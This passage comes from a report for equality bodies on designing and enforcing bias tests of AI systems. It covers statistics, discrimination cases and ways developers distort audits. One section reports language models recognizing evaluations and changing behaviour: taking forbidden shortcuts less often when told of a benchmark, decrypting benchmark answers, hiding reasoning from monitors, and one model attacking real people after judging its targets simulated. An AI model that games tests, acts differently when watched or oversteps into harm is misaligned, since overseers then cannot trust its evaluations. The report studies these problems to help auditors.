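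The confidence interval in the last row is a range of gaps that fit the result reasonably well. If about 30% of the men pass, the lawyer can state the rule more simply. A measured gap of more than about 4.2 points means that the tool passes fewer women, and a gap of less than about 1.7 points rules out a true gap of six points. Anything in between is inconclusive. Without that third category, the vendor could present an inconclusive test as one that found no problem.

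Everyone has to accept the rule before the test because afterwards each side will know which rule favors it. The raw outputs also matter because if the authority keeps only a summary, nobody can later check the calculation or find out whether the problem was limited to one employer.

The equality body could attach this page to its reasoned request under Article 77, although the article does not oblige the market surveillance authority to follow it.

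### Why the test needs 856 women and 856 men

A pass rate of 24% is four-fifths of a pass rate of 30%. US agencies use four-fifths as a rule of thumb, and generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. EU law has no such fixed ratio. The equality body can use the four-fifths figure to decide how small a gap the test should be able to detect, but it cannot assume that a European court will treat it as the legal threshold.

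The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the men's pass rate and p₂ is the women's. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figure 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For the CV tool:

n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² = 7.85 × 0.3924 / 0.0036 ≈ 856

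A test with only 100 women and 100 men would have a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction, twice the size of the gap. The vendor could run such a test in good faith, find no significant difference and tell the equality body that the tool is fair.

The lawyer does not need to do this calculation herself, but she should know how her choices affect the number of people the test needs. To detect a gap of three points instead of six, the testers would need about 3,550 people in each group. To reduce the risk of missing a six-point gap from 20% to 10%, they would need 1,146 in each group. Few employers receive that many applications for sales jobs in a year, so the testers would probably have to combine records from several employers and check that the gap does not come from just one of them.

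### A chatbot and a rare harm

Some harms are too serious to measure as a gap between groups. Suppose a patients' organization hears that a chatbot told someone to stop taking a prescribed heart drug. The organization wants to know how often this happens, so its specification needs to set a limit on the frequency instead of comparing groups.

The company replies that its staff asked the chatbot 300 questions about medicines and found no dangerous answers. This shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, since a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of giving 300 safe answers. With a million conversations a day, a rate just under 1% could mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

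That figure holds only if all the conversations are like the ones in the test. If only one in 100 concerns medicines, there are 10,000 such conversations a day and the upper limit is about 100 failures a day. The patients' organization should therefore define the people affected narrowly, as people who ask about a drug they have been prescribed. Testing the chatbot on recipes and holiday plans would add thousands of trials without a failure but show almost nothing about this harm.

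The organization might decide that it can tolerate one failure in 10,000 of these conversations, or about one a day. The testers would then need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, so the rule for reading the result should state in advance that one failure means the company has not met the one-in-10,000 limit.

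The 30,000 trials should vary the drug, the wording and the reason the person gives for wanting to stop, rather than repeat one question. They should use the version of the system and the settings that ordinary users get. Each trial should start a new conversation, unless the organization is worried about advice that gets worse over a long chat.

Someone also has to decide which answers are dangerous. The organization can define the harm in plain words, such as "tells the person to stop a prescribed drug without telling them to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first", and a pharmacist can add examples of borderline answers. Reading all 30,000 answers by hand would take too long, so the testers would probably use another AI model to flag suspicious ones and have pharmacists check a sample of the rest. If that model flags only 90% of the dangerous answers, the testers need about 33,000 clean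 trials instead of 30,000.

### Exam software in Amsterdam

Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France decided complaints about algorithms before Article 77 applied. The results depended heavily on what the complainants asked.

Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that watches students through their webcams. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the program sometimes failed to find Pocornie's face and ejected her from the exam with messages such as "room too dark". Pocornie, who is Black, suspected her skin color was the cause.

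She complained to the university, which denied any discrimination and asked Proctorio about it. Proctorio answered that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with the software. The university's question had the same weakness as "test it for bias", because Proctorio could answer it by citing an investigation that the university had not specified.

Pocornie then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In December 2022 the institute found in an interim ruling that she had presented enough facts to presume discrimination. The university had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof this way because complainants can rarely see how a decision was made.

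On October 17, 2023, the institute ruled that no discrimination had occurred in this individual case, according to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023). The university had blamed an unstable internet connection. It had also argued that the problems with the software were universal, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). Pocornie's glasses also came up in the case.

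Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that the institute did find discrimination in how the university handled her complaint. The university had left it for seven months. But Erasmus Magazine reported that the institute did not blame the university for failing to have the software checked beforehand, because the university had relied on Proctorio's own information under the pressure of the pandemic.

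The case depended on what had happened to one student, Pocornie. That is very hard to establish afterwards, because her skin, glasses, lighting and connection could all have played a part. A finding about her, in either direction, could not show whether Proctorio fails to find dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones. That wider question is in some ways easier to answer. Testers could have asked a few hundred volunteers with different skin tones to log in under the same lighting and on the same connection, with and without glasses, and counted the error messages.

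### Job adverts on Facebook

Complaints about Facebook's job adverts started with a comparison of which groups saw them. Global Witness, a nonprofit, ran experiments in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, worked with Global Witness and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to assess Facebook's system for displaying job adverts. In February 2025 the institute found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it displayed job adverts to Dutch users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The institute also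 held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought a similar complaint in France (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). On October 10, 2025, the Defender of Rights, France's equality body, also found indirect discrimination. It gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta rejected the ruling that November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

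| | Exam software, Netherlands | Job adverts, Netherlands | Job adverts, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the software disadvantage this student because of her skin color? | Does Facebook show job adverts differently to women and men? | The same |
| Who supplied the evidence | The student; then the university, which also cited its supplier | Global Witness, from its own experiments | Global Witness, from its own experiments |
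| What decided the outcome | The university rebutted the presumption in this individual case | Meta could not show that its algorithm did not discriminate | The system treated users differently because of their gender |

The campaigners did not need to know how Meta's algorithm worked. They had a clear comparison between women and men, and a harm anyone could understand, which was never seeing the advert for a job. They also did not have to show that Meta intended the result, because indirect discrimination does not require intent.

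The form of the question may not fully explain the difference between the cases, because Meta built the algorithm and could have changed it, while the university had only bought the exam software. Still, a nonprofit with no access to the code made a stronger argument about thousands of people than a student could make about her own exams.

The burden of proof also partly filled the role of the last row in the specification by settling in advance who would lose if the evidence remained unclear. In a test without such a legal rule, the requester should write down who loses in that case. However, neither equality body can enforce its findings as a court would, so even a requester who wins the argument with a well-designed test may not get the system changed.

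### Testing for ethnic bias

The specification for the CV tool requires each applicant's sex. Testing for ethnic bias in the same way would require each applicant's ethnicity. Unlike sex, ethnicity is in the "special categories" of personal data under EU data protection law, along with health, religion and sexual orientation, and organizations generally may not use such data without a specific legal ground. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it has no evidence of ethnic bias when it has never had the data to test for it.

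Equality lawyers had trouble getting evidence of discrimination long before AI hiring tools existed. The *European equality law review* (2026) includes an article on access to evidence of racial or ethnic discrimination in France and how data protection law affects that access.

The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, and only if they:

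- cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data;
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names;
- let only authorized people see it and document their access;
- do not transfer it to other parties or let them access it;
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
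- record why they needed it.

Companies can use the exception before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, because according to the amendment's preamble it is also meant to help them prepare. The CV vendor could start checking for ethnic bias now. An employer could too, but the new paragraph that covers employers does not require them to check.

The ban on access by other parties seriously hinders outside testers. Article 4a names only providers and deployers, so it gives an equality body or its expert no right to collect ethnicity data or receive it from the vendor. It is also unclear how the ban fits with Article 74, which entitles market surveillance authorities to a high-risk system's training and testing data. An authority that wants the ethnicity data would be wise to identify a separate legal basis first.

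The equality body can still ask the vendor or employer to run the calculation under the test specification and hand over only totals, such as how many applicants of each ethnic group passed. It would then have to trust whoever did the counting, unless an authority could supervise. The equality body could also recruit volunteers who explicitly consent to the use of their data, although volunteers may differ from ordinary applicants.

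Invented CVs avoid the problem, since made-up people have no privacy to protect. Testers can give the same CV a typically Dutch name and a typically Moroccan one without knowing any real person's ethnicity. If that test answers the question, the condition on synthetic data means the vendor should not be using real ethnicity data at all. But as with career breaks, invented CVs may miss a rule that looks neutral but excludes more people from one group, such as a preference for applicants from certain neighborhoods.

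The deletion rule also conflicts with the row on raw outputs. The vendor has to delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias, and after that nobody can repeat the analysis. The specification should require the testers to save the totals, the method and any scores they can keep without the sensitive data, and to have a second analyst check the calculation before the data is deleted. That analyst would have to work for the vendor or employer, because outsiders are not allowed to see the data.

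The EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that the use of sensitive data should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary", but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still counts the wider exception among the changes that weaken or complicate the Act's safeguards. EDRi is right that more organizations may now handle the data. But for an equality body, the bigger disappointment is that the rule lets companies look for bias without giving outsiders a way to do so.

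### Guidance for equality bodies

Several guides written for equality bodies can help the lawyer with her specification. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook published by the equality bodies' network Equinet, Mittelstadt (2024) advises equality bodies to study the technical standards that support the AI Act. Providers that follow these voluntary standards are presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will largely determine which bias tests a vendor runs and what it documents.

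Mittelstadt notes that manufacturers play a central role in writing standards, while civil society groups tend to have a secondary role. A vendor could follow a standard without ever measuring what the equality body wants to know. The lawyer can compare the standard with the first five rows of her specification to see what is missing, which may also help her explain why the documents are insufficient. The handbook predates the July 2026 amendment, so its account of how to request documents is out of date.

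An organization may first deny using AI at all. In *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*, Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) expect some public bodies to claim that their automated systems fall outside the Act because they do not learn or adapt. They urge equality bodies to treat adaptiveness as optional in the legal definition and not to decide whether a system counts as AI by the particular technique it uses. They wrote the guidelines for the Council of Europe, an international human rights organization separate from the EU. The guidelines focus on the public sector but include a chapter on employment.

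The newest guide is probably the most useful for an individual complaint. Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou wrote this step-by-step method for caseworkers, which the Council of Europe published in September 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026), the method helps caseworkers identify the systems involved in a case, gather the information they need, assess it legally and technically, and find possible remedies. Equality bodies from Belgium, Finland and Portugal took part in the project. According to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026), staff from equality bodies and human rights institutions tried out a draft at a seminar in Brussels in April.

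A guide cannot provide requesters with a testing laboratory. Digital Watch's *Workshop 1* reports that Milla Vidina of Equinet suggested public facilities to help regulators, academics and civil society groups investigate and test algorithms. The EU's testing support structures will provide some of this help, but only to market surveillance authorities.

### Whether a lay specification is too crude

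A statistician might object that a lawyer's specification will produce a crude test. She could easily have asked for a comparison of all women and all men who applied through the tool, without the words "for the same jobs". Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied for two kinds of job:

| | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales jobs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Office jobs | 160 of 800 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
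| All jobs | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The tool passes women and men at the same rate for each kind of job. The six-point gap appears only because more women applied for the office jobs, where fewer people of either sex passed. A lawyer who saw only the bottom row might accuse the vendor of discrimination the tool had not caused.

This is a good reason to let an expert revise the specification. The expert can compare applicants within each job, choose a better statistical method or find out that the employers' records are incomplete. The lawyer still wants to know whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

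Some changes that look just as technical would alter the question. For example, the expert might suggest comparing only women and men with the same length of unbroken work experience, which also sounds fair. But if the tool deducts ten points for a career break, this would hide the penalty, and a tool that rejects many mothers could pass the test. Whether employers may treat a career break as a lack of qualification is a legal question, so the lawyer has to decide it.

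The expert might also suggest matched pairs of invented CVs because they are cheaper. If the tool rejected only the woman in 6% of the pairs and never rejected only the man, about 130 pairs would give the same 80% chance of detecting the problem as 1,712 real applicants. The pairs would be a sensible addition because they could show whether the tool reacts to sex itself, but on their own they would miss any effect of career breaks.

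The lawyer and the expert could agree that he may change the last six rows if he explains why, but needs her written consent to change any of the first five. All changes would have to be made before anyone sees a result. European drug regulators already have a stronger version of this control when they approve a company's study protocol, and they employ their own scientists to exercise it. A small equality body might need to pay an independent statistician for a few days to read the vendor's proposed changes and tell the lawyer which ones would alter her question.

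## How a developer can distort a requested test

The vendor of the CV-screening tool will usually know about a test long before it starts, because the equality body has to go through the vendor's documents first. The vendor's engineers also control the tool, the records and the connection that the testers use. Some companies have used such control for gaming, which means making a test result look better than the production system's real behavior. Regulators have hardly ever ordered tests of AI systems, so most documented cases of gaming come from social media companies, public rankings of chatbots and a carmaker.

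### Delay and narrow readings

A company can postpone a bad result by delaying the test. The best evidence of deliberate delay concerns a new rule rather than a test. Several governments wanted Meta to verify the identity of everyone who advertises on Facebook and Instagram, because scammers were buying adverts under false names. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026, first published December 2025) describes internal documents on how Meta responded.

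Under the timetable in the documents, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme a year before it expected regulation and ask for time to let it work. Six months later it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If a government then made verification compulsory for everyone, staff were to keep discussing an extension. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, so delay was worth a lot of money.

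In Taiwan, Meta was given more time at its request but did not fix the problem to the government's satisfaction. Regulators then threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. Outsiders know about the timetable only because Reuters obtained the documents.

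Delay would do more damage to a test of the CV tool. The employers might no longer have their logs when testing starts, and if the vendor updates the tool every month, testers who start six months late will examine a version six updates newer than the one that rejected the women.

A company can also answer promptly but read the request narrowly. When the European Commission examined X's decisions, it found that the company had read the words "systemic risks" this way. If the equality body asked the CV vendor for its "bias tests", the vendor might hand over every document with that title but leave out a spreadsheet in which an engineer had compared the scores of women and men. The equality body would have no way of knowing that the spreadsheet existed, so it would do better to ask for any comparison of results by sex, whatever the vendor calls it.

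### A version prepared for the test

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that anyone could download. It announced that the model had come second on LMArena, a popular website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted a different version, which it described in the announcement as experimental and optimized for conversation.

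People who downloaded the public model soon noticed that the version on LMArena gave long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the public one was much plainer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and criticized Meta for not making clear that it had customized the model to please voters. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and denied a separate rumor that it had trained the models on test questions.

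*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena, which runs the same ranking, let a few favored companies test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4.

A company that tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score will tend to report an inflated one, because every score includes some luck. If it submits ten equally good variants, one will probably get an unusually lucky set of votes. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the website's scale, a model that leads a rival by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. The researchers also submitted their own variants and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the underlying models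 were identical. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions.

These rankings were voluntary. Meta broke no law by entering a special version, and it disclosed in the small print that the version was experimental. But a vendor could also submit a special version for a compulsory test, and the CV tool would be harder to check than Llama 4 because the public cannot download it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

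Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when regulators tested them. They passed the American test, in which regulators measured a new car's exhaust in a laboratory while its wheels turned on rollers and the driver followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads in California. The nonprofit expected the American models to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, along motorways and up hills.

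On most routes, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. A BMW tested the same way generally stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment probably did not cause the high readings.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper explanation. Its software used signals such as steering wheel position to detect the official test, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. Around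 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, which confirmed that the deception was deliberate.

The regulators could test any car in their own laboratory, but Volkswagen knew exactly how they would test it. The university's researchers had less power and no access to the software, but they found the problem by measuring the cars in normal use.

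According to a 2017 investigation by The New York Times, Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The company then showed those officials a version of its app with cars that did not exist. Current and former employees revealed the tool. Uber at first defended it as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, but later prohibited its use against regulators.

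### Why predictable questions are a weakness

An AI vendor could distort a test if it could recognize the auditor's test cases. Suppose an equality body submits 500 invented women and 500 invented men, and the vendor's tool would normally pass 120 of the women and 150 of the men. The vendor could close the gap by passing 30 more of the invented women, without changing how the tool treats real applicants.

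Researchers have studied this problem since about 2019, when Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues popularized the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair system look fair. Their paper showed that a company could give simple, reasonable-looking explanations for an unfair model's decisions. Other early work examined companies that publish a carefully chosen sample of decisions as evidence of fairness. In 2022, Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang asked how an auditor should choose questions if the company might change its model after answering them.

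*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) examines audits in which the auditor's only access is through a connection the company provides for that purpose. If the company knows the questions and how the auditor will calculate fairness, it can answer with a second model that passes the audit. The auditor cannot detect this from the answers, because an honest company with a fair model might have given the same ones, so the auditor learns nothing about the system the company actually uses.

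A company is less able to distort a test if it can't change its answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that a company must give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The company could still switch to any other model that gives the same answers to the questions already asked but different answers to others. More flexible types of model offer more such alternatives. For models flexible enough to fit any data, the paper proves that no way of choosing questions does better than picking them at random.

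*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if the auditor sends all the questions at once, because the company can then work out the whole set of answers before giving any. Sending questions one at a time also lets the auditor follow up on odd answers.

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor uses cryptography to hide the real questions among a larger set of possible ones, so the company can no longer correct only the answers being checked. The company could still make the system behave well across the larger set and badly on other questions, so the set has to resemble the system's real use.

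All of this assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines the case where several auditors pool their results and one of them secretly works with the company. That auditor can report false answers even if the company answers every question honestly. The risk is realistic if the company helps pay for one of the auditors.

These papers mostly prove what a dishonest company could do, and do not measure how many companies do it. To guard against such distortion, the lawyer at the equality body can specify the question, the measure and the pass mark in advance without showing the vendor the CVs. Volkswagen, by contrast, knew the whole emissions test in advance, including the car's speed at each second.

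### When the model recognizes the test

People at Volkswagen and Uber decided to treat examiners differently. Advanced language models can now recognize many tests even though no one programmed them to. Their training data includes a lot of writing about AI evaluations, and test scenarios often look artificial.

On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it follows restrictions when breaking them would be easier.

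The figure shows that, in that evaluation, the model almost routinely suspected it was being tested. It does not show that the model was sure, since it only had to consider the possibility. It also does not show that the model behaved better as a result, because a model could suspect a test and carry on as usual. The percentage also comes from tests alone. If the model raised the same suspicion in 96% of real tasks, it would not be distinguishing between the two.

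A low figure would not have been very reassuring either, because models do not have to write down everything they work out. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI's findings, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AISI's post, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

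To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to compare what the model does when it recognizes the test with what it does when it doesn't. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with six models, using long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misunderstood the test's purpose.

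Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling a model the evaluation's real objective shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false objective shifted them substantially in the other. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary use. In these tests, the models looked less safe than they were in use, which is the opposite of what a cheating developer would want.

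A small experiment on a different model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

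The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The added line showed Fable 5.2 that this was a test and also gave clues about what the test measured, and Hsu and Arnesen had found that such clues matter. If that is right, testers should worry less about whether a model detects a test and more about whether it can infer which answer they hope to see.

In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal state connected awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how those choices changed, or whether they made the model look safer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

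Recognizing a test can also lead a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that during a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained that way is misleading, but Anthropic did not arrange it and published the problem itself.

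A model may also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

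None of this is deceit by a developer. Test awareness has appeared in models from competing companies in different countries, which would be hard to explain as a trick by one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

A developer could take advantage of a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It would be deceiving the testers if it trained a model to behave well only in tests, or if it knew that a model did so and presented the good results as typical. The cause of a misleading result makes little difference to how far the requester can trust it, but matters a great deal in deciding whether the developer deserves a penalty. A simple CV tool that only scores applicants is unlikely to develop the ability to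 recognize a test, but a tool built on one of the latest language models might.

### Missing data and cleaned-up searches

A requester who receives data instead of running a test depends on the company to include all of it. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how people interacted with links on its platform, through a partnership called Social Science One. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, because the company had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect.

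The missing half mattered because people who take little interest in politics probably read different things. Suppose 20% of the politically active users clicked on a false story, but only 4% of the others did. The true figure for all users would be 12%, but a researcher using the dataset would report 20%.

The error lasted more than a year and a half. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found it by comparing the dataset with Facebook's public report on popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Gary King, the co-chair of Social Science One, said in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* that dozens of papers had relied on the data by then. One team had just published a study of whether other known gaps in the dataset could bias research. The team had to depend on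 Facebook again to learn how the new gap had affected its results, and it accepted the company's invitation to investigate, as it explained in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*.

Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error. The Independent reported that researchers had lost months of work and that at least one worried the company was undermining them on purpose. No public evidence supports that suspicion, and the company could plausibly have mishandled such a large dataset by accident.

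The dispute over Facebook's role in the 2020 US election is more complicated, because the data was accurate. Outside academics worked with Meta on an experiment in which some users saw posts in chronological order while a control group kept Facebook's normal algorithm. The study, published in *Science* in July 2023, found that users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Many readers concluded that the algorithm was not to blame for much.

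However, the control group did not have the normal algorithm for the whole experiment. In early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes to push down unreliable news about the election, according to Courthouse News. The original paper did not mention these changes. Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and his colleagues pointed out the overlap in 2024. If the changes removed a lot of misinformation from the algorithmic feed, the experiment could not show how that feed would compare with the chronological one in an ordinary month.

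*Science* acknowledged in an editorial that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta responded that it had announced its election measures publicly at the time. That is a fair answer to any charge of secrecy, and Meta had a good reason for the measures. The response is less convincing as a defense of citing the study as evidence that Facebook does not polarize Americans.

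The third case involves a public source of data, Meta's Ad Library, a website where anyone can search for adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scam adverts Meta let through, and Meta described these searches in an internal document as a "simple test" of its performance. According to Reuters, Meta's staff identified the celebrity names and other keywords that people in Japan used to look for scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, until four days passed without a hit. A Japanese politician praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the verification rules that Meta feared.

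Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries. One document described the aim as making problem adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Nobody in Japan seems to have noticed, and the practice became public through internal documents.

Stone said the clean-up was not misleading, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Deleting scam adverts does protect people, but the regulators were using a few searches to judge millions of adverts, and the clean-up made those searches unrepresentative. Audit researchers would recognize this as a company correcting its results on a known test. The fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, because those reports are not limited to the regulators' keywords, although Meta counted them itself.

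### Choosing what to publish

After a test, a company can publish the results it likes and withhold the rest. Companies did this with chatbot rankings when they tested many variants and revealed only one score.

The same thing could happen with the CV tool even if the vendor ran every test honestly. The specification called for 856 women and 856 men, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a six-point gap. A vendor that ran the test ten times on different applicants would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one result with no significant difference, and about a one in five chance of getting at least one that seemed to rule out the gap. Someone who saw only that result could not tell that the vendor had run the test ten times. European drug regulators reduce this problem when they approve a study's protocol before it starts and expect a final report whatever the outcome.

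Agreements with outside evaluators can also restrict publication. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under terms that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor wording changes and some improvements in method but did not change their conclusions.

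Anthropic therefore seems to have used its veto with restraint in this case. But readers learn that a company had a veto only when it allows a review to be published. If a developer blocked a bad review, the public would see the good ones and might never know the bad one existed. A requester who cannot avoid a veto clause should at least insist on the right to announce that a test took place and that the developer stopped publication.

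### Mistakes and real fixes

Companies can produce misleading results unintentionally. Facebook's incomplete dataset and Volkswagen's software both misled outsiders, but Volkswagen built its software for that purpose. Intent is hard to prove from outside. Volkswagen's became clear when the company confessed, and Meta's and Uber's through documents and employees. A company's response after someone finds the problem is often more informative. Facebook admitted its error, apologized and began correcting the data, although the update took weeks. Volkswagen spent over a year giving false explanations.

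Honest mistakes tend to go in both directions, so if a vendor's records were just badly kept, some of the gaps should make the tool look worse. If every error makes the tool look better, the equality body has a reason to look more closely, though not proof that the errors were deliberate.

Real fixes are harder to classify because the test may prompt them. Suppose the CV vendor checks its tool after receiving the test specification and finds that it deducts ten points for a career break. If the vendor removes the deduction for every employer and applicant, the request has already done some good, and punishing the vendor would be perverse. If it removes the deduction only on the testers' connection, or restores it after the test, it has distorted the result, as Volkswagen did by programming cars to cut emissions during tests.

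Even a genuine fix can hide what happened earlier. The old version rejected the women who applied last year, and a test of the new one would show nothing wrong. The vendor should be free to repair its tool at any time, as long as it tells the equality body what it changed and when, and keeps a working copy of the old version.

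## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. An equality body can check the CV-screening tool similarly if it can observe the tool outside the connection the vendor set up for the test.

### Comparison with ordinary use

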